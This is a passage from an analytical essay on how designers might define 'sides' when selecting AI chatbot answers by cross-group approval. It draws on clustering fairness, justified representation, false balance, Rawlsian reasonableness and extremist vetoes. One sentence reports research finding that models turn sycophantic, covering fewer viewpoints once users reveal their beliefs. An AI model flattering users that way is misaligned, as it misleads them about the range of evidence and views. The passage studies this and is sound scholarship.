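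Inferred positions also depend on who takes part. The most active 10% of raters cast 61.5% of all ratings, so they have the most influence on which sides a model finds. Speakers of smaller languages have very little. Only 1,921 of the 2.3 million notes were in Greek script, and their median number of ratings was 19, compared with 37 for notes overall. If Greek speakers disagreed among themselves in a distinctive way, a model fitted to everyone's ratings would probably miss it. Survey researchers can correct for this by recruiting a balanced sample, which is harder for a platform that relies on volunteers.

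### Raters adapt to the rule

Inferring sides from ratings assumes that people would rate in much the same way however the designers used the results. Bertani and colleagues studied a change in X's rule by comparing 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after it. Until 28 February 2022, X based a note's status on the share of raters who found it helpful. It then switched to the model described above and told contributors about the change.

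Contributors' estimated positions gradually became less sharply divided into two camps. The model behind these estimates may exaggerate camps, but Bertani and colleagues also looked directly at how contributors rated one another's notes. The share of negative interactions rose from 0.320 to 0.390, but criticism followed camp lines less closely. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

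The results were similar for contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But X didn't assign the new rule at random, and other things on the platform changed at the same time. Bertani and colleagues also asked ten outsiders to judge 160 of the notes. Notes from after the rule change scored higher on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

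Contributors may have become more willing to credit the other camp's good notes, but they may also have been following incentives. New contributors have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome, and pointing out a flaw takes less work than checking a note's sources. If people rate strategically, the software may show two sides moving closer together even though nobody has changed their mind about vaccines or immigration. Designers could check by asking some of the raters about these issues directly. They would also have to update the list of sides from time to time, since it might become inaccurate once an AI starts using it.

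### A place for every large group

Stray and colleagues suggest that future surveys could find the sides with proportionally representative clustering. This method treats each person's opinions as a point in space and chooses $k$ positions to represent everyone. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that if $n$ people share $k$ positions, a group of $n/k$ people with similar opinions deserves one of them.

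Formally, take any group $S$ of at least $\ell n/k$ people, where $\ell$ is a whole number, and let $y$ be the distance between the two members who are furthest apart. The chosen set of positions $X$ must satisfy

$$\left|\{c \in X : d(i,c) \le y \text{ for some } i \in S\}\right| \ge \ell$$

where $d(i,c)$ is the distance between person $i$ and position $c$. In words, at least $\ell$ of the chosen positions must be within $y$ of some member of the group. A group whose members think almost alike is entitled to a position very close to their own. A looser group is entitled only to one in its general area.

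Suppose nine people say how much immigration they want on a scale from 0 to 100, and the designers want three sides. Three want none and answer 0. Three would admit only refugees and answer 10. The other three want much more but disagree about how much, answering 60, 80 and 100. Since $n/k$ is 3, each group is entitled to a position.

K-means, the method Polis uses, would give a different result. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between people and the centre of their group. With one centre for each group, the total is 800, all of it from the people who answered 60, 80 and 100. Merging the people at 0 and 10 and dividing the third group in two lowers the total to 350, so k-means combines two sides that have a real disagreement about refugees. Aziz and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example of two small circles and a large one.

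Their own method works as follows:

1. Give every person a weight of 1.
2. Draw a circle around every person's opinion and let all the circles grow at the same rate.
3. When people with a total remaining weight of at least $n/k$ have the same position inside their circles, choose that position.
4. Reduce those people's total weight by $n/k$.
5. Continue until there are $k$ positions.

In the example, the three people at 0 share a position even when the circles have a radius of zero, so the method chooses 0 and reduces their weight to zero. It chooses 10 for the same reason. The circles then grow to a radius of 20, at which point the ones around 60 and 100 meet at 80, and the method chooses 80. A reader would probably have picked the same three sides.

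People use up their weight only on positions within their circles, so by the time a large enough group runs out of weight, it has the positions it is owed nearby. Aziz and colleagues use this to prove that a solution always exists and that a computer can find one quickly. An earlier standard of fairness sometimes has no solution.

The method was designed for choosing representatives, so it can list the same side twice. If six of the nine people had answered 0, they would have been entitled to two of the three positions, both at 0. That makes sense for a committee, where a second seat brings a second vote. Under max-min approval, a second copy of a side has no effect, because both copies always approve at the same rate. It also takes a place that could have gone to another opinion among the other three people. Designers who want distinct sides would have to modify the rule.

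They would also have to decide how to measure the distance between opinions. If a survey asked ten questions about whether immigration affects wages and one about refugees, people who disagreed only about refugees would seem close together. Participants have some control over this in Polis because they write the statements, whereas the designers control it in an ordinary survey. The choice of $k$ also matters, since groups smaller than $n/k$ have no guaranteed place.

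### Representation without a list

Another approach is justified representation, a standard for choosing $k$ items based on which items each of $n$ people approves of. If a group of at least $n/k$ people all approve of the same item, at least one of them must approve of something in the chosen set. Every such group counts as a side, and one person can belong to several. The designers don't name the groups in advance.

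Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, illustrate justified representation with an example of six users, three red and three blue, and three places for comments. One moderate from each colour approves of the same three comments. The other two reds agree on a comment that no blue user likes, and the other two blues agree on one that no red user likes. A max-min rule scores each moderate comment at 33% and the other two at zero, so the moderates' favourites take all three places and the other four users see nothing they approve of. Justified representation requires one comment for the remaining reds and one for the remaining blues, which still leaves a place for a moderate comment.

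Max-min approval has this weakness even when no side is missing. Red and blue were both on the list, but the rule served only the members of each side closest to the other.

Revel and colleagues tested the standard on comments about campus protests from two online sessions with about 300 Americans each. They scored each comment by its lowest approval rate among people on the left, in the centre and on the right, and first selected the eight highest-scoring comments for each of ten questions. On average, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight. Requiring justified representation reduced this to 4%, and the total score without the requirement was only about 6% higher. In this case, including something for nearly everyone lowered cross-group approval only slightly. However, participants had voted on only some of the comments, so the researchers used a model to estimate the missing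 votes.

They also tried a classifier that scores comments for qualities such as nuance and respect without using anyone's votes. Its selections met the standard on all ten questions, whereas those based on political groups met it on only five. This may mean thoughtful comments appeal to more kinds of people than three political labels can capture. But Revel and colleagues warn that the model may simply have predicted more approval for longer comments, which the classifier also tends to score higher.

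The standard is easy to meet, because one satisfied member is enough for a whole group. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that if seven opinions are selected, two popular ones might be enough to meet it, and the other five could be anything. They compared it with a balanced version, in which each chosen opinion has to represent roughly the same number of people, and with their own version, which also avoids near-duplicates. Their version usually left the fewest people unrepresented when only two or three opinions were selected. Ranking opinions by their lowest approval rate in any political group found those with the broadest agreement, as expected. No method was best on every measure. The main results come from only two controversial questions about protests, although the findings were similar in data from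 a citizens' assembly in Britain.

A chatbot usually gives one answer, so it can't show each group a different comment. But a long answer contains several arguments, and designers could use justified representation to choose which ones to include. They could then ask people whether the finished answer was acceptable. These two steps might conflict, because an argument that satisfies one group can put off another. A conservative participant in the PARETO study might have welcomed a paragraph against abortion and still disliked the reply because of the next one.

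Designers would still have to decide whose approval to count. Revel and colleagues ask whether a platform should include all its users or only those who saw the post. For a chatbot's answer about abortion, the choice might be between polling the people who ask about it and polling all adults. If most of those who ask are young women considering an abortion, the two polls could produce different groups and different answers.

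## When a position is too small or too poorly supported to count

Stray thinks testers can handle three to five groups, but a survey can reveal far more positions than that, so designers have to leave some out. They could exclude a position because few people hold it, because little depends on it, or because the evidence is against it. A position is fringe if very few people hold it or very little evidence supports it. Some positions are fringe by only one of these measures, since millions of people can believe something false.

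| Position | Do many people hold it? | Does much depend on it? | Is the evidence against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | No | No | Yes |
| Humans aren't warming the climate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaf children shouldn't get cochlear implants until they can decide for themselves | No | Yes, for deaf children | Evidence alone can't settle it |
| Pineapple belongs on pizza | Yes | No | Evidence can't settle it |

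All three tests exclude people who believe the Earth is flat, but they give different results for other groups. A headcount includes people who deny human-caused climate change, along with the holders of any harmful view that is popular enough. It also excludes opponents of early implants, whom the other two tests include. Climate deniers are excluded if designers go by evidence.

### Counting people rather than ideas

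Stray judges whether a position is significant mainly by whether many people hold it, or "perhaps" by whether it is consequential to many people. This follows from his argument for equal respect, since "people are not their ideas". He also gives the practical reason that people shut out of a political system for their bad opinions still have those opinions, and the conflict may turn into a struggle for raw power.

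His test case is the shape of the Earth. Normally, he thinks, a chatbot needn't argue for a flat Earth, because hedging such a well-supported fact would be tiresome and there is no end of nonsense to refute. He makes two exceptions:

- If the user believes the Earth is flat, the answer should include the best arguments for that belief. Leaving them out would be disrespectful, and Stray hopes the arguments for a round Earth would prove more convincing.
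- If an important policy depended on the Earth's shape, perhaps even people who know it is round should see the arguments for a flat one. Stray would rather let a consequential false belief "fail on the merits" than ignore it.

We can't tell from the flat Earth example which test Stray is relying on, because the flat Earth position fails all of them. He mentions the strong evidence for a round Earth, but evidence isn't part of his definition of a significant position. Climate denial would be a harder case for him. Many people hold that view and it affects policy, so it would count as a side under his definition, whoever was asking.

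Being on the list of sides also gives a group a say in which answer wins, and an answer can discuss the arguments for a flat Earth without flat-earthers having that say. Suppose one answer explains why those arguments fail, and 10% of flat-earthers and 95% of other people approve of it. Another answer says only that people disagree about the Earth's shape, and 60% of flat-earthers and 30% of other people approve. If flat-earthers are a side, max-min approval selects the second, evasive answer, because its lowest approval from either side is 30% rather than 10%. This happens however few flat-earthers there are. Flat-earthers might rate the first answer higher if the survey asked whether it fairly represented their view among others, as Stray originally proposed. But respect for a flat-earther who asks a question seems to require only that the chatbot take his arguments seriously.

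There is some evidence that people learn less from a chatbot they think is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive if they had first read that it was biased against their party. This supports Stray's concern for the user's trust only indirectly, because the experiment varied what people read about the chatbot's politics, not whether its answers included their view.

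Stray wants the flat-earther to read both cases, but current models may not provide them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism* compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in online discussions.

The paper reports that models covered fewer of those claims once users revealed their beliefs, and it attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A flat-earther who revealed his belief might read mostly arguments for a flat earth.

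### Going by reliable sources

Stray presents his standard as a formal version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but the policy has a different cutoff. The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, quotes the policy as "including all verifiable points of view which have sufficient due weight". A view's weight depends on its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the general public.

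Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, gave editors a rough guide in 2003. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters who are easy to name. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in its own article. The article on the Earth leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, but a separate article describes it in detail. Readers who look for the subject can find it, much as Stray would have a chatbot discuss the flat Earth with someone who believes in it.

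This approach handles climate denial better than a headcount does, because a false belief can't qualify just by spreading. But evidence isn't the only test, since Wales's guide excludes a tiny minority's view even if it is true. A correct new theory therefore has to wait until other people publish work on it. The approach can also disadvantage groups that publish little. If few deaf adults write for newspapers or academic journals, their objections to early implants may seem less significant than they are.

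Somebody also has to decide which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors settle this through discussion and keep a list of their ratings. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Wikipedia co-founder Sanger objects that a supposed consensus can be a single controversial position, and that if editors have to enforce it, it may be neither a consensus nor neutral. His objection is strongest where sources disagree about values and much weaker on questions like the shape of the Earth, where independent lines of evidence agree and anyone can check some of them.

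### How many sides a small group needs

Choosing sides by how many people support them can leave out small groups even when nothing is wrong with their position. The clustering rule described earlier guarantees a place on a list of $k$ sides only to like-minded groups that make up at least $1/k$ of the people polled.

| Number of sides | Smallest group sure of a place |
|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 25% |
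| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 5% |

With Stray's three to five sides, a group needs between a fifth and a third of the population to be sure of a place. Smaller groups may still get a place, but they aren't guaranteed one. Guaranteeing a place for a 5% group would take a list of 20 sides, and for the disparaged minority in the earlier example, at 3%, it would take 34. If the public were ten equal groups with clearly different views, a list of five sides would leave at least half of them without a side of their own.

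Each side added to the list needs enough ratings to measure its approval reliably. In the PARETO survey, Stray and colleagues collected about 186 ratings, on average, for each type of reply on each issue. A group making up 5% of raters would have supplied about nine of them, which is too few. Designers could recruit more members of a small group, but only if they already knew the group existed. More sides also tend to make answers longer and harder to read.

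Stray responds that minority positions need representation, but not every one in every answer. Designers could apply this by counting a small group as a side when the question particularly affects it. Opponents of early implants would then be a side when a parent asks about implants, but not when someone asks about hearing aids for the elderly. This rule would need limits, because a false belief can also have serious consequences. Parents who refuse vaccines have a lot at stake in an answer about vaccine safety, and so do other children who might catch measles from theirs.

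### A benchmark that gives small groups equal weight

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many of the reasonable views on a question an AI's answer covers. It uses a definition from earlier work that counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Climate denial could therefore count as reasonable solely because enough people agree with it.

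In practice, they found the views by polling 1,208 Americans:

1. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words.
2. For each question, they rated how well the answers of eight AI models represented their perspective, from 1 to 5.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and an algorithm adapted from Polis grouped people who had voted alike. Each group counted as one view.
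4. An answer covered a view if the group's average rating was at least 4.

A model's score is the average share of views its answers covered. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight covered it raised the score to only 0.69.

The researchers also calculated a version that weights each view by the size of its group. On gun control, they found six views. An answer that covered only two of them, the demand for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 0.33 if all views counted equally and about 0.66 if they counted by size. Equal weighting protects small groups, but only about 60 people answered each question, so the 5% who held the mixed position were about three people. One person's rating could decide whether an answer covered their view.

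The results also fit the earlier worry that a test for partisan slant can overlook a missing position. On 15 political questions, the models that covered more views tended to be those Americans had judged more slanted in the study by Westwood and others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while covering few views. But the comparison included only seven models, so the pattern may be due to chance.

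The procedure doesn't remove views that the evidence contradicts. The researchers avoided the problem by choosing questions about values that facts alone couldn't answer. If they had asked whether vaccines cause autism, the belief that they do would have counted as a view if a group of participants held it, and a model would have had to satisfy that group to get a full score. Wu and Bodhwani warn that any such score depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. They argue that researchers should check whether the views are valid as well as how many an answer covers.

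### What readers conclude from two opposing views

Journalists faced the problem of false balance long before chatbots existed. False balance means presenting two positions as similarly credible when the evidence strongly favours one. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it.

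The Boykoffs studied what newspapers printed, but not what readers concluded from it. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the effect on readers, beginning with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated its overall score on a review website. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The difference between the groups was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in three versions of the experiment, which had 195, 300 and 301 participants respectively. It was largest in the version that made participants rate each excerpt, and so pay attention to it.

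He then showed 393 people the results of a poll of leading economists. In one case, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy, and only 2% disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from an economist on each side. The comments made people see less agreement among economists on questions where nearly all of them agreed, but made little difference on questions that divided them. People who read the comments were also less likely to think economists agreed enough to guide policy. This happened even though the exact percentages were on the same screen as the comments, and the order in which the two appeared made no difference.

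Koehler chose subjects on which few people have strong opinions, so his results might not apply to climate change. Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed, even when the consensus view appeared beside them. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, also found that falsely balanced coverage of climate change lowered these estimates, especially among supporters of free markets.

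Imundo and Rapp also found that the harm disappeared when participants went on to read a statement about the weight of the evidence, and some of their beliefs became more accurate than before. This is more encouraging than Koehler's result, perhaps because a statement explaining what experts agree on works better than a table of percentages, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Rapp stresses in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* that people often lack the time or skill to evaluate information themselves. A chatbot that includes a fringe position should therefore say plainly how little expert support the position has.

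### Balanced chatbots and sceptical users

A chatbot can win trust by leaving that statement out. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Shreya Dubey and others at European universities.

The researchers' chatbot offered eight news stories about climate change. Four supported climate action, and four argued against it or called climate change a hoax. In the first study, 177 Americans used the chatbot, and those inclined to believe conspiracy theories trusted it more than the others did. A second study of 58 people compared believers in climate change conspiracy theories with nonbelievers and had a similar result.

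Both groups generally liked the chatbot, so it would probably do well on a test of cross-group approval. Dubey herself warns that it gave misleading views the same weight as a scientific consensus. The experiment didn't measure whether people ended up with a less accurate idea of what scientists think. However, in the first study, the conspiracy believers spent less time on the mainstream summaries than on the contrarian ones, so they may have learned little from the balanced presentation they liked.

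Ordinary chatbots don't necessarily drift towards false balance when a user expresses doubt. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models, varying how sceptical the user sounded, and found that none of the models retreated to false balance. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, Meta's Llama model used phrases asserting the consensus about three times as often. On vaccines, though, its rebuttals of myths became weaker. Five rounds of growing pressure also weakened its statements of basic climate facts, while its rebuttals of climate myths grew stronger.

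These models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, and nobody had trained them to win sceptics' approval. Training a model with sceptics as a side could change how it responds to them. Other tests have found problems in models without such training. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of chatbots' health answers in which researchers checked for faults including false balance between science and non-science. They designed the questions to draw out bad advice, so the share of problematic answers may be lower in everyday use.

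### Whether opponents would keep an answer accurate

Stray expects his standard to favour accuracy. He argues that if people on each side care about evidence, they will withhold approval from an answer that omits important evidence or relies on a fallacy. The answer with the highest equal approval should then be one of the most rigorous.

His argument remains untested. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, asking whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. Their finding that opposed groups can approve of the same answer therefore doesn't show that the answer would be accurate when one group is wrong about the facts.

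Seeking approval from opposing groups may not favour accurate answers, because people object to what they believe is false, whether or not it is. A climate scientist would reject an answer that called warming a hoax, but a sceptic might reject one that said humans were causing it. The answer both sides approve of may be one that avoids the subject. Dubey's results add to this doubt, since people with few conspiracy beliefs also responded well to a chatbot that gave contrarian stories half the space.

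Researchers could test Stray's argument on questions where experts overwhelmingly agree. They could ask people on both sides to rate several answers, have experts score the same answers for accuracy, and check whether the answers with the highest equal approval were also accurate. They could also include versions with and without a statement about the weight of the evidence, to measure how much that statement lowers approval.

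Designers can avoid part of the problem if they define sides by what people want and judge factual claims by the evidence. Opponents of a carbon tax would then be a side whatever their reasons. The AI's answer could give their best arguments, such as the cost to poor households, while stating that humans are warming the climate. Opponents who worry mainly about fuel bills could approve of that answer. Those who think warming is a hoax might not, and if they made up most of the side, the designers would have to choose between a higher approval rate and a true statement about the climate.

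## Whether extremists should count as a side

Designers can correct a climate sceptic's facts and still take his worries about fuel bills seriously. That approach doesn't work for a movement that wants to strip an ethnic minority of its citizenship. Correcting any false claims the movement spreads about the minority may not change its aim, and if enough people share that aim, the movement will pass any test of size. It is extremist because it rejects the equal standing of others. A position that endorses violence is also extremist, however many people hold it. Someone who wants to abolish income tax may be far from the political centre without being an extremist.

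### Why some people's approval might not be needed

The philosopher John Rawls asked how a state could justify its power to citizens who disagree about religion and morality. In *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, Badano and Nuti (2024) reconstruct his answer. People who think freely and carefully will still disagree, because the evidence on hard questions is complex and their life experience affects how they weigh it. Rawls called such obstacles to agreement the burdens of judgement. Because of them, a state can't base its constitution on one religion or philosophy. It has to offer reasons that citizens could accept as free and equal members of a fair system of cooperation.

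Rawls required this acceptance only from reasonable citizens. He defined a reasonable person as someone who proposes fair terms of cooperation to others as equals and keeps to them if others do. She also accepts that the burdens of judgement lead decent people to different conclusions, so she doesn't expect the state to enforce her own. This moral standard has little to do with intelligence or moderation. A monk who believes that every other religion leads to damnation can meet it if he doesn't expect the state to enforce his faith. A well-read racist fails it because he doesn't treat people of other races as equals.

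Rawls expected unreasonable views to survive in any free society. He thought the practical task was to contain them "like war and disease" so that they didn't overturn just institutions, but he said little about how. The philosopher Jonathan Quong says more in the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*. He argues that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing, just as nobody has a right to steal on the grounds that the owner's interests don't matter. He objects to the purpose of the march, so his argument would still allow the same people to march against a hospital closure.

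If a law needed everyone's acceptance, someone who wants to enslave his neighbours could block a law against slavery. Van Schoelandt (2014), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, examines the objection that if the state must justify its power to all citizens, it can't legitimately stop deeply illiberal people from violating others' basic rights. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, argues that there would be nothing moral about giving a veto to the most sadistic brute. Max-min approval gives every listed side something close to a veto, so designers who use it face the same difficulty.

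The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that political decisions affect unreasonable people as much as anyone else, so if other people's agreement is necessary, theirs should be too. Lister replies that unreasonable people keep their vote and their freedom of speech. The restriction applies only to the reasons that other citizens act on when they vote. This reply is less reassuring for an approval survey, where the ratings are the votes. Extremists whom the designers exclude can still vote in elections and criticise the chatbot, but they have no influence over which answer wins.

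Stray and colleagues cite another of Rawls's ideas, the veil of ignorance, in support of equal approval. People behind the veil choose principles of justice without knowing their position in society, so they can't favor themselves. Someone behind it might fear belonging to a faction that nobody listens to, but would have more reason to fear belonging to the minority whose citizenship that faction wants to take away.

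### A group that must recognise itself

If only reasonable people's acceptance matters, somebody has to decide who is reasonable. *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (Estlund, 1998) shows why this is hard. Estlund takes the Rawlsian principle to be roughly that nobody may use a doctrine to justify political power unless all reasonable citizens can accept it, and that nobody else's acceptance is necessary. By "doctrine" he means any factual claim, moral principle or practical proposal. The principle is itself a doctrine, so it too must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens before anyone may use it to justify political power.

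Estlund illustrates the test by replacing reasonable citizens with redheads. A doctrine would then need acceptance from every redhead, but from nobody else. Many redheads would reject this principle as absurd, so it would fail its own requirement.

A group can pass only if each member thinks that all members of the group, and nobody outside it, have the right to reject a doctrine. Estlund calls such a group insular. If $R(i)$ is the set of people who have that right in person $i$'s opinion, a group $C$ is insular when

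$$R(i) = C \quad \text{for every } i \in C$$

Reasonable citizens might meet this condition, but so might many other groups. Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a religious sect many of whose members died in a 1993 battle with federal authorities at Waco, Texas. If every Branch Davidian believed that only fellow members' objections should count, the sect would meet the condition just as well as reasonable citizens do. The two groups can't both have the final say, because each denies the other's right to reject anything.

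Estlund concludes that Rawls's followers must claim that their standard is true, not merely that reasonable people accept it. Rawls had hoped to avoid claims of truth in politics. Estlund would make an exception for this one standard and judge all other doctrines by whether reasonable citizens can accept them.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that counts only sides that reasonable people regard as reasonable. A group of white supremacists could approve a list of supremacist factions just as unanimously. The company can't solve this problem by collecting more ratings, because it would first have to decide whose ratings to collect. It has to defend people's equal standing as its own moral commitment.

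Lister doubts that even reasonable citizens would pass Estlund's test. To illustrate his argument, suppose five parties stand in a row from left to right, and each considers a party reasonable if it is no more than two places away. A list of all five fails because party 1 rejects parties 4 and 5. Parties 2, 3 and 4 accept one another, but a list of just those three fails because it leaves out party 1, which party 2 accepts, and party 5, which party 4 accepts. No other list of these parties passes either.

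A list of neighbouring parties passes only if the party at each end accepts the party at the other end and rejects its own neighbour just outside the list. Lister finds it implausible that they would, because people who only just count as reasonable probably set the limit in a different place from everyone else.

Lister reports Estlund's reply, which is that people qualify only if they accept the correct standard for who qualifies, so anyone who would set the limit elsewhere doesn't count. This guarantees agreement, but only by definition. It would also disqualify people who fully accept everyone's equality and merely want to hear from one more party. Designers therefore shouldn't expect the sides on a list to agree about where it ought to end, even if all of them are reasonable.

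### Reasonable answers in AI research

AI researchers have also limited pluralism to what is reasonable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a reasonable answer, and Poole-Dayan and others later used that definition in their benchmark. In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues use the term for the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and call a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole set.

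Besides the definition's two tests, evidence and public support, designers may add restrictions of their own, such as safety rules. Sorensen and colleagues describe two ways to apply the definition:

- Designers could survey people, group similar answers together, and then remove those with too little support or those that fail some other filter.
- They could write a list of unreasonable answers and use a language model to check whether a reply implies any of them.

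Rawls and these researchers mean different things by "reasonable". A sect of 300 people who respect everyone's rights is reasonable in Rawls's sense, but would be too small to pass a test based on support. A party that wants to expel an ethnic minority is unreasonable to Rawls, but would easily pass that test with 20% of the vote. Only the designers' restrictions would keep it out, and the definition leaves open what those restrictions are. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is reasonable can be subjective or arbitrary.

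Their definition gives minorities one safeguard. If the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds agree with an answer, it counts as correct, and the model needn't present alternatives. In most countries, a chatbot could simply say that citizens of every race should be able to vote. But the safeguard weakens as fewer people agree. If a third of the public came to favour taking the vote away from a minority, the question would become contested just when the minority most needed protection.

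### The danger of shutting people out

Stray and colleagues would count dangerous views as a side once enough people hold them to create a recognisable controversy. They value freedom of expression, and they predict that a faction excluded from democratic processes will probably attack democracy. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe for this prediction.

*Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2000) starts from the premise that no argument can reconcile all of people's values, so politics will always involve conflict. But democracy can change the form of that conflict. Mouffe distinguishes antagonism, a struggle between enemies who try to destroy each other, from agonism, a struggle between adversaries who fight each other's ideas without questioning each other's right to defend them. She wants democratic politics to turn antagonism into agonism.

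Mouffe argues that too much emphasis on consensus can have the opposite effect. If the main parties all offer much the same thing, people who disagree have no democratic outlet for their passions. They may lose interest in politics, or turn to religious, ethnic or moral identities that leave less room for compromise. At worst, she warns, the result is "an explosion of antagonisms". A chatbot that blurred every disagreement to keep both sides content might add to this danger, but one that stated each side's case strongly needn't. Ovadya and Thorburn say that the goal of bridging is to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it.

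Mouffe doesn't argue for including everybody, though. The adversaries in her account share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. In a later article, *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she writes that those who reject the basis of pluralist democracy "cannot form part of the agonistic struggle". She disagrees with Rawls partly about how to justify the limits. He presents them as requirements of morality or reason, while she thinks people should admit that the limits are political decisions and take responsibility for them.

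Her argument therefore supports counting a party that wants far less immigration but accepts that all citizens are equal. It gives little support to counting the movement against the ethnic minority. Stray's prediction about excluded factions may still be right, but it needs separate evidence.

European history also gives reason to be wary of including extremists. The political scientist Karl Loewenstein wrote in 1937 that anti-democratic movements had used democratic freedoms to destroy democracy, as Hitler had in Germany. Supporters of militant democracy think the state should restrict such movements before they take power, for instance by banning parties. In 2023, the German Institute for Human Rights published a study of the grounds for banning the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, and a heated debate followed.

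Badano and Nuti would allow bans only as a last resort, because suppressing political views is itself illiberal. They match the response to the danger:

| Situation | Who should act, and how |
|---|---|
| At any time | The state, through gentle measures such as what schools teach |
| Support for liberal democracy is weakening | Citizens, party members and local governments, by opposing extremist views without legal force |
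| Democratic institutions are under real threat | The state, through legal repression |

They would also address any legitimate grievances that drive people to extremist parties, such as severe inequality, while refusing their demands for exclusion. Leaving an extremist group off an AI company's list is much milder than banning a party. The company is closest to the citizens and local governments in the second row. But those citizens act because democracy is weakening where they live. A company that applied one list worldwide would make the same choice for countries in very different conditions.

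Stray and colleagues accept that representing the holders of some positions would be inappropriate, and give imminent incitement to violence as an example. This exception is much narrower than Rawls's. Suppose a movement campaigns peacefully for a constitutional amendment to take away a minority's citizenship. Rawls would not require its members' acceptance, but Stray and colleagues would apparently count the movement as a side if it were large enough.

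Stray also sees nothing wrong with building moral commitments into AI systems, and notes that all the major AI companies already try to prevent racist answers. The two positions are hard to combine, because if the chatbot won't argue that the minority should lose its citizenship, the movement's members may not find any answer that represents their view fairly. Counting them as a side would then add a side that disapproves of every answer.

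### A side that no answer can satisfy

Suppose designers list two ordinary political camps and an extremist movement as three sides. They have two candidate answers, and the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Extremists | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Q | 30% | 30% | 12% | 12% |

Max-min approval selects Q, which raises approval among the extremists by two points and lowers it on each of the other sides by 40. Minimising the gap between sides also selects Q, because its best and worst rates are 18 points apart, versus 60 for P. If the public consisted of 450 people on each ordinary side and 100 extremists, choosing Q over P would win the approval of two more extremists and lose that of 360 other people.

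The extremists get their way here because they dislike everything. As long as their approval rate is the lowest for every answer, max-min approval selects the answer they dislike least, regardless of what the other two sides think. This defeats the purpose of the rule, which is to stop any group from being overruled.

The choice of which answer everyone else reads may reflect sampling error rather than what the extremists want. If designers showed each answer to a separate sample of 200 extremists who liked both equally, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two points roughly half the time.

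If a shared source must keep everyone's trust, Answer Q also does little to achieve that. Of every 100 extremists, 88 still don't approve of the answer, so most extremists have as much reason to leave as before. Meanwhile, the chatbot has become much less acceptable to people who might have stayed.

Ordinary opponents seem much easier to satisfy than extremists. In the PARETO survey, Stray and colleagues found that participants gave a balanced reply very low ratings only 4% of the time. But both sides on each issue held positions common in American politics, and the survey didn't single out a group that objects to other people's equality.

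Designers could drop any side in which no candidate answer reaches, say, 20% approval. This rule would remove the extremists and select P, but it would also remove a mistreated minority if every candidate answer demeaned it.

A better remedy may be to divide each side's approval by the highest rate that any candidate achieves with that side. For P, the extremists' rate becomes 10/12, or 83%, and the ordinary sides' rates become 100%. For Q, the ordinary sides' rates become 30/70, or 43%. The lowest figure is 83% for P and 43% for Q, so P wins. This still protects the disparaged minority in the earlier example, whose approval was 5% for a prejudiced answer and 60% for a fairer one, because the prejudiced answer scores only 5/60, or about 8%, with that minority.

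But this remedy depends on which answers the designers test. Suppose they add the movement's own manifesto, which 90% of extremists and 5% of each other side approve of. The extremists' best rate is now 90%, so P scores 10/90, or 11%, and Q scores 12/90, or 13%. Q wins again, although nobody has changed their opinion of either answer and the manifesto comes last. To prevent this, the designers would have to exclude the manifesto, which would require them to judge its content.

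### Excluding a person, a view or a way of arguing

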